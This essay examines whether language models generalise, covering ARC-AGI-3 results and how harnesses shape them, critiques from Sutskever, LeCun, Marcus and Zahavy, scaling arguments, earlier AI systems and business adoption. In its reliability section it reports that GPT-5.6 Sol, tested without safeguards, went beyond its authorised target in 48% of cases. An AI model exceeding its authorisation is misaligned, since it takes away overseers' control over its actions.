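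ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The solver receives a screen of 64 by 64 cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions and no stated goal. It has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly hard levels. The score for a level is

(h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more.

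The best model at the release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get about the same score by finishing the first of five levels at human speed in four of the 55 test games and failing everything else. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each game on their first try. An average person would score much lower. OpenAI puts the average tester at 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

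### One model, two scores

A language model can't play a game by itself. Another program has to turn each screen into a prompt, pass the model's move to the game, and decide how much of the history goes into the next prompt. Researchers call this program a harness. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the same model with two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
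|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning behind earlier moves and condensed the history when it grew too long, using features OpenAI had built for its own products.

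OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness that runs it. In July, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells, that limit allows about 42 screens, but a person needs about 50 moves for one of the longer levels. The model could therefore lose the record of its first moves before it finished a level. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

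Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW's own earlier coverage had also made. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's test and still got only 38.3% on easier games, so most of Astra's result must come from the model.

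The Standard harness is better for ranking companies' models because all of them work under the same conditions. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions researchers who attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as managing memory and containing no advice on playing the games.

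Some harnesses include such advice, and the skill they add comes from the people who wrote it rather than from the model. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score in one game from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

### What is left of Chollet's argument?

The foundation had expected that even models that learned to win would need many more actions than people. In less than six months, Astra surpassed both this prediction and the benchmark's standard of human efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result makes it hard to argue that language models can only retrieve patterns close to their training data.

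The score counts only the actions Astra takes inside the game, while Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience. Astra's earlier experience includes an enormous amount of text and an unknown amount of practice on similar games. The private games differ from the 25 public ones by design, which makes narrow preparation less useful. Still, OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether it did. If it did, some of Astra's apparent speed at learning is skill it already had from that training.

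Astra used few actions but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a tester earned roughly $13 to $18 per game. However, prices for a given level of performance have tended to fall.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection is as good a reason to discount models' recent success as it was to discount their earlier failures. ARC Prize does not call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a person. The benchmark games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

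The foundation's paper also argues that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where training could check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. Success on the games doesn't rebut this argument. The claim about models fits the experiments on reinforcement learning in single subjects, but the claim about people is too strong. In a 1982 experiment, Griggs and Cox asked students which cards they had to turn over to check a rule. Almost nobody chose correctly when the rule concerned letters and numbers, but about three quarters did when it concerned the legal drinking age. People also reason better about what they know, so the difference from models is probably one of degree.

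### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. Companies collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them. He suspects that they also choose much of their reinforcement learning with public tests in mind, which would explain why models do better on tests than they do at useful work.

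The analogy doesn't quite establish that models lack the second student's talent. The second student did well after 100 hours of practice, but the first might also have done well by then and kept practising. As Chollet argues, heavy practice hides how quickly someone learns. To find out, we would have to watch a model learn something it hasn't practised, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few attempts to test this. Ten months after the interview, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, which is evidence against Sutskever's claim, at least for small, closed worlds.

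Sutskever's broader evidence is how little data people need. A child encounters roughly 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. The teenager knows far less than the model, as Sutskever admits, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

Comparing how much language a model and a teenager learn from is difficult, partly because the model learns a far wider range of things. But even if its range equals that of a thousand specialists, it has read about 100 times as much per specialist as a teenager has read or heard. Range therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it.

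Children also learn by seeing, so comparing only the words they hear with a model's training text understates how much data they get. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, based on 16,000 waking hours at 20 megabytes a second. At about four bytes a token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a tenth as much. However, most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason and speak well without sight.

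Evolution also gives people a head start. The human genome holds at most about 800 megabytes, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Genes therefore can't contain anything like a trained model's knowledge, but they can specify a very good way of learning. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but he thinks mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain why people learn them so well. He concludes that people have a better learning method than models do.

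One of Chollet's examples makes this less certain. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, a task that resembles everyday navigation. When asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point. New skills may be easy to learn when they draw on old ones, and this may be true of parts of mathematics. The comparison is fair for an employer, who cares how much teaching a new worker needs regardless of where the worker's head start came from, but not as a verdict on whether training could ever produce a good learner.

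Sutskever also doubts that 100 times the scale would transform what models can do, though he grants that it would make a difference. The corrected Chinchilla formula can't settle this. It predicts that 100 times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 4%, but that is more than half of the loss that scaling can remove. The rapid progress since his interview doesn't clearly refute him either, because better training methods may account for much of it. Sutskever has a stake in the answer, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach.

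### LeCun, Marcus and Zahavy

LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In a 2022 podcast with Lex Fridman, he said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions. This doesn't refute his wider argument for systems that learn from video how the world changes, because describing what happens to an object is much easier than handling one.

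In 2023, he added a mathematical argument. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with a probability of

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token (e) is 0.1% and errors are permanent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 20,000 tokens practically never. But reasoning models often write more than 20,000 tokens and get better results for it, because they can correct their mistakes.

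Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well between their training examples and badly beyond them. In one early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it changed the final 1 to 0. In 2020, he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

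Current models handle stories like that easily. GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and the essay's forecast that progress would soon stall has held up poorly. But his explanation fits the shift-cipher results well, since even reasoning models did worse when the answer was improbable text. Marcus also recommends combining neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules, and a model that writes and runs a Python program to decode a cipher does something close to that.

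In "LLMs can't jump" (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't make the leap to new principles, though he accepts that they can find patterns in data and deduce results from principles. The title refers to a diagram by Einstein, in which scientists leap from experience to basic principles and then deduce consequences that they can test. Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907 with the thought that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. At the time there was very little evidence that a new theory of gravity was needed, so a system that only looked for patterns in the data would have had no reason to propose one. Zahavy thinks a machine would need to simulate physical experience to make such a leap.

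Progress in mathematics doesn't counter his argument, because proving a theorem mostly means deducing it from principles that people already have. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to countering it, because Astra had to invent hypotheses about hidden rules and developed its own compact notation for them. But people had designed those rules for other people to discover within about twenty minutes. His argument, however, relies on a single extraordinary case. Hardly any scientist has made a leap like Einstein's, so a model that can't make one could still do most scientific work.

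### Reliability, vision and physical work

Sutskever gives an example of unreliability from programming. Someone asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises but introduces a second one. When the person points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

A benchmark usually reports how often a model succeeds on one attempt, but a business may need it to succeed every time. In *τ-bench* (2024), the company Sierra tested GPT-4o on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The model completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but under 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, it would have completed about 2% of tasks all eight times. GPT-4o was therefore dependable on some tasks and much less so on others, and a shop couldn't identify the dependable ones from its average score.

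METR found a similar gap in GPT-5, which completed half of the software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. It succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 25 minutes. Newer models manage much longer tasks at both success rates.

Developers can quickly reduce some kinds of unreliability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the improvement may not carry over to every later model. Live Science reports that OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

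Vision has lagged behind language. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024) tested four leading models on tasks that people find trivial, such as telling whether two circles overlap or counting the points where two lines cross, and they averaged about 58%. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. Poor vision also affects professional work. GPT-5.2, for example, diagnosed patients more accurately from written findings than from images. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't measure vision, because the harness gives models each screen as text.

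The gap is widest in physical work. The AI Index put robots' success rate on household tasks at about 12%. Claude Fable 5.2's gains with a simulated robot are a sign of rapid progress, but a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real objects. Sutskever thinks a robot can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but that robots are still far from learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does.

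These failures may come from gaps in the training data. The web contains many explanations of how to replace a tap but almost no recordings of the forces in a plumber's hands. If so, more recordings should help, and nothing in the design of the models rules out progress. But developers would have to collect recordings for each kind of physical work, whereas people had already written most of the text for their own reasons.

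## Why would the three properties together take AI further than earlier waves?

A developer who has to collect new recordings for plumbing, then for cooking, then for nursing is in much the same position as MYCIN's engineers, who needed new rules for every subject. People who expect language models to go further than earlier systems think developers have escaped this problem for work done in text. Their argument has five premises:

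1. Training on broad text gives one model many abilities at once.
2. A prompt applies those abilities to a new task at little cost, with the weights unchanged.
3. More compute and data improve both the abilities and the model's use of prompts.
4. One investment in a model therefore serves a great many tasks.
5. Income from those tasks pays for the next, more capable model.

Companies that sold expert systems never satisfied the second premise. The fourth premise holds only if getting and using a model's answers are both cheap. The fifth depends more on customers and investors than on neural networks.

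### Sutton, Gwern and Ngo

The oldest of three well-known versions is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers usually work as if their compute were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton describes the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision, and names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows.

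These examples support the third premise but not the others. Deep Blue, one of Sutton's examples of success, could only play chess. It also contained more human chess knowledge than his account suggests. A method can be general even when every system built with it is narrow, as with AlphaZero. Language models don't fit the lesson perfectly either. Sutton wants systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a model trained on human text contains much of what people have discovered. He criticised language models for this reason in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

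Gwern's essay about GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, connects the first three premises. A network will memorise if it can, because storing some sums takes less space than storing a method for addition. But it can't store every sum on the web, so with enough data the method takes less space. Gwern applies the same reasoning to tasks. If the training text contains a huge number of slightly different tasks, learning each one separately takes too much space, and the network does better to learn how to pick up a task from its context. GPT-2 may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to reach that point. Gwern's argument fits the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, whose small networks started to solve new number problems only after training on thousands of different ones.

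Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that, once researchers have a design that scales, training larger networks on varied data is enough to produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that scale is necessary but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece. The evidence since 2020 falls between the two. Reasoning models needed a new kind of training, but developers added it to the same basic network without having to design a separate module for each ability.

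Gwern also admits that the argument had never seemed convincing before it worked because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, the useful abilities might have required more scaling than was feasible. Gwern knew of nobody who had made quantitative predictions of GPT-3's abilities. The explanation is therefore partly hindsight and is little help in predicting which ability will come next.

The third version comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), which distinguishes two routes to very capable AI. On the task-based route, developers train a system for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate device for each use of electricity. On the generalisation-based route, a system acquires broad skills and then handles new tasks with little or no further training. Ngo's main example is people, who can do mathematics even though evolution never selected them for it. He expects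 the task-based route to work well where practice is plentiful, but a chief executive's decisions can take years to play out, so a system can't practise that job thousands of times.

Developers in 2026 combine the two routes. Pretraining is generalisation-based, while reinforcement learning on mathematics and code looks like the task-based route applied within a single model. If most valuable skills need their own data, as Andrew Ho argues, one model could cover many jobs but still not the ones Ngo thought required generalisation.

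### Are all three properties needed?

Some earlier systems had only part of the combination:

| System | Training | What a new task required | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | One game at a time | A new encoding and a new network | Very large for its time |
| MAML (2017) | Many tasks of one narrow kind | A few examples and a small change to the weights | Small |
| BERT (2018) | Books and Wikipedia | Labelled examples and a separate fine-tuned copy | 340 million parameters |
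| GPT-2 (2019) | Web pages | A prompt, which often failed | 1.5 billion parameters |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Web pages and books | A prompt, usually with examples | 175 billion parameters |

AlphaZero shows that scale can't replace breadth. Gwern points out that GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else.

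MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, could adapt quickly but only within a narrow range. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine at Berkeley designed it to find starting weights from which a network could learn a new task in a step or two. With θ as the starting weights, α as the step size and ∇L(θ) as the gradient of the task's loss, one step gives

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Ordinary training sets θ to make the loss low before this step, while MAML sets it to make the loss low afterwards, across many practice tasks. Suppose the practice tasks are multiplying by 2 and by 4, the model has one weight, and each step moves it halfway to the correct value. The best starting weight is 3, and one step moves it to 2.5 or 3.5. For multiplying by 100, one step from 3 reaches only 51.5.

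In experiments, MAML learned to tell five unfamiliar handwritten characters apart from one example of each, with almost 99% accuracy. On the same kind of test with ordinary photographs, its accuracy was about 49%, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers trained separate networks to classify images, fit curves and control simulated running robots, and none could switch to another family of tasks.

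BERT had breadth but could not be prompted. It was still very useful, and Google put it into its search engine in 2019. But each new task needed a labelled data set and a model of its own, so prompting matters most for the many small jobs that would never justify making them.

GPT-2 had broad training and responded to prompts, but weakly. A model doesn't need GPT-3's size to do better, since Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao studied, does so with about 4 billion parameters. But Alibaba reports training the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training Qwen3-4B took 8.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times as many as training GPT-3.

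These systems also differ in design, data and purpose, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one property. Two experiments described earlier do better. Brown and colleagues varied the size of the model but not the amount of text, and Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks but not the amount of training. The results suggest that in-context learning is largely a result of breadth and scale. A developer therefore doesn't have to invent it separately, but can't count on prompting to work without enough of both.

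### What one model saves, and what checking costs

Suppose a company wants to automate twenty office jobs, such as sorting complaints and extracting dates from contracts. All the figures are invented. Building a separate system for each job and maintaining it for three years costs $600,000 per job, or $12 million in total. With a general model, the company pays $2 million for access, security and staff, plus $50,000 per job to write and test prompts. The total is $3 million, a saving of $9 million.

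Now suppose each job involves 100,000 cases a year, or 300,000 over the three years. The saving is then $1.50 per case. If an employee costs $60 an hour, that saving pays for 90 seconds of work. The general model loses its advantage if staff have to spend 90 seconds longer checking each of its answers than checking a specialised system's. If connecting the model to the company's databases adds $150,000 per job, the time left for extra checking falls to one minute.

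More generally, with k as the extra cost of checking and integration per job, the two approaches cost the same when the number of jobs is

n = 2,000,000 / (600,000 − 50,000 − k)

| Extra checking and integration per job | Jobs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $0 | About 4 |
| $150,000 | 5 |
| $300,000 | 8 |
| $450,000 | 20 |
| $550,000 or more | The general model never becomes cheaper |

Adding more jobs reduces each job's share of the $2 million but doesn't reduce k. Likewise, a developer with millions of customers can spread an enormous training cost until each customer's share is small, but each customer still has to check the work.

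How much checking a model needs depends on where its errors fall as well as how many it makes. Two models might both be right 90% of the time. If one makes all its mistakes on contracts in foreign languages, staff can check only those, but if the other makes mistakes anywhere, they have to check everything. In the example, staff who had to check only one case in ten could spend ten minutes on each and still break even. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with other coauthors, have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

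The example also shows why a general model might take AI into new work as well as make existing automation cheaper. A company wouldn't spend $600,000 on a system to automate a job worth $100,000 over three years. But if it has already paid for the general model, automating that job is worthwhile as long as checking and integration cost less than $50,000. Most businesses probably have many more small jobs like this than large ones.

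### Earlier promises of generality

Earlier AI systems raised such hopes too. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing that obstacle became the next goal. In one of Newell and Simon's illustrations, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car needs a battery, so he has to find a repair shop.

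GPS could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1969, Newell and George Ernst had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem. For each one, a person had to describe the objects, the possible actions and the differences from the goal that each action could reduce. Writing such a description is manageable for a puzzle with three pegs but not for a job like running a hospital.

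Cyc took nearly the opposite approach. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that people stay dead after they die. His team wrote the knowledge by hand in a formal language, and Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017, after over 1,000 person-years of work, it had more than 24 million rules and assertions. It found some commercial uses but never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had in mind.

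Both projects fail at the first premise. GPS had a general method but no easy source of knowledge, while Cyc had a great deal of knowledge that people had to write for it. A language model gets its knowledge from text that people wrote for other reasons, and it can often use that knowledge on a task that nobody has described formally. Users can observe this for themselves, whereas Lenat's customers had to trust that Cyc would be able to read as promised.

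But past failures are also a reason to distrust confident forecasts, whatever the technology. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes a forecast from around 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The forecast is attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who later disputed the quotation. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, had once dismissed language models as toys, but he changed his mind when they became useful in his own work.

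He compares the belief that language models have hidden limits to the observation that building a taller tower will never get you to the Moon. Known physics limits towers, but nobody has found a similar law for language models, and they have already done several things people thought they couldn't. He still expects some obstacle, because technologies that grow by many orders of magnitude usually meet one, but he can't say what it will be. He thought that within a few years the models might reach expert-level performance on most or all valuable intellectual work, or might plateau.

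Carlini's example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years, then halved over the next five. Landing people on the Moon made no money directly, so the programme depended on continued public support, even though the rockets had not reached a physical limit. Language models have paying customers, which makes the comparison less worrying, but investors could lose patience, as Congress did, if income fails to keep up with the cost of training.

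### Capability and adoption

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and it spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

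Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that its impact will be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The first is a new capability, such as a language model, and the second is a product, such as a code editor built on that model. The third is early adoption, for example by people who use the editor to make simple apps. The last is adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better computers are available.

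This objection applies to the argument's conclusion about the economy, not its claim about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that gradual effects don't show AI to be continuous with past technologies, since an unusual technology could also begin slowly. That is correct, so we can't use the history of electricity to predict how long the slow period will last.

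Adoption can also speed up when the product improves. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone used reasoning models for almost a year after their release, until GPT-5 began choosing one automatically when a question required it. Users didn't have to learn anything new and could keep typing requests in ordinary English, whereas factory owners in 1890 had no comparably simple way to start using electric power.

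The evidence from businesses mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller firms stayed at 22%. Across all firms, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before.

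Like the 37%, the share of firms reporting large benefits, with at least 5% of operating profit from AI, stayed flat, at about 6%. This suggests that profits weren't growing much at firms that already had some. Nearly three quarters of the firms with large benefits had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, much as the successful factories did with electric motors, compared with a quarter of the others. The survey can't show that redesign caused the profits, and respondents may overestimate their own productivity. One firm in five limited its use of AI because of running costs, so the low price per task in the second premise doesn't hold everywhere.

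Software offers more direct measurements. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone:

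| Measure of output | After adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions | 1.3 |

The closer a measure is to a finished product, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. Zero would mean that they can't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for one stage of production is

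output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's output and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A alone raises the final output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises the final output by 26%, and any further increase adds less than a percentage point. Even with unlimited AI output, the company would need about 59% more human effort to double the final output, unless AI took over some of the reviewing.

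The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use. This could matter, because 32% of respondents in the McKinsey survey said their organisations had built something with coding agents instead of buying it. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not remove every difference between them and the comparison group.

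Other estimates are far lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised developers' code output by 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, though the trial used tools from early 2025. The size of the gain depends on the tools, the developers and how output is measured.

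Slow adoption could eventually limit capability too, because it reduces the income in the fifth premise. But AI companies can use their own models without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise. METR attributed most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress in 2026 to the company's use of AI in its research, which suggests that a model can contribute to its successor directly as well as through sales. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. Money is one of those bottlenecks for developers, because they still have to buy the chips for their research even if a model speeds it up.
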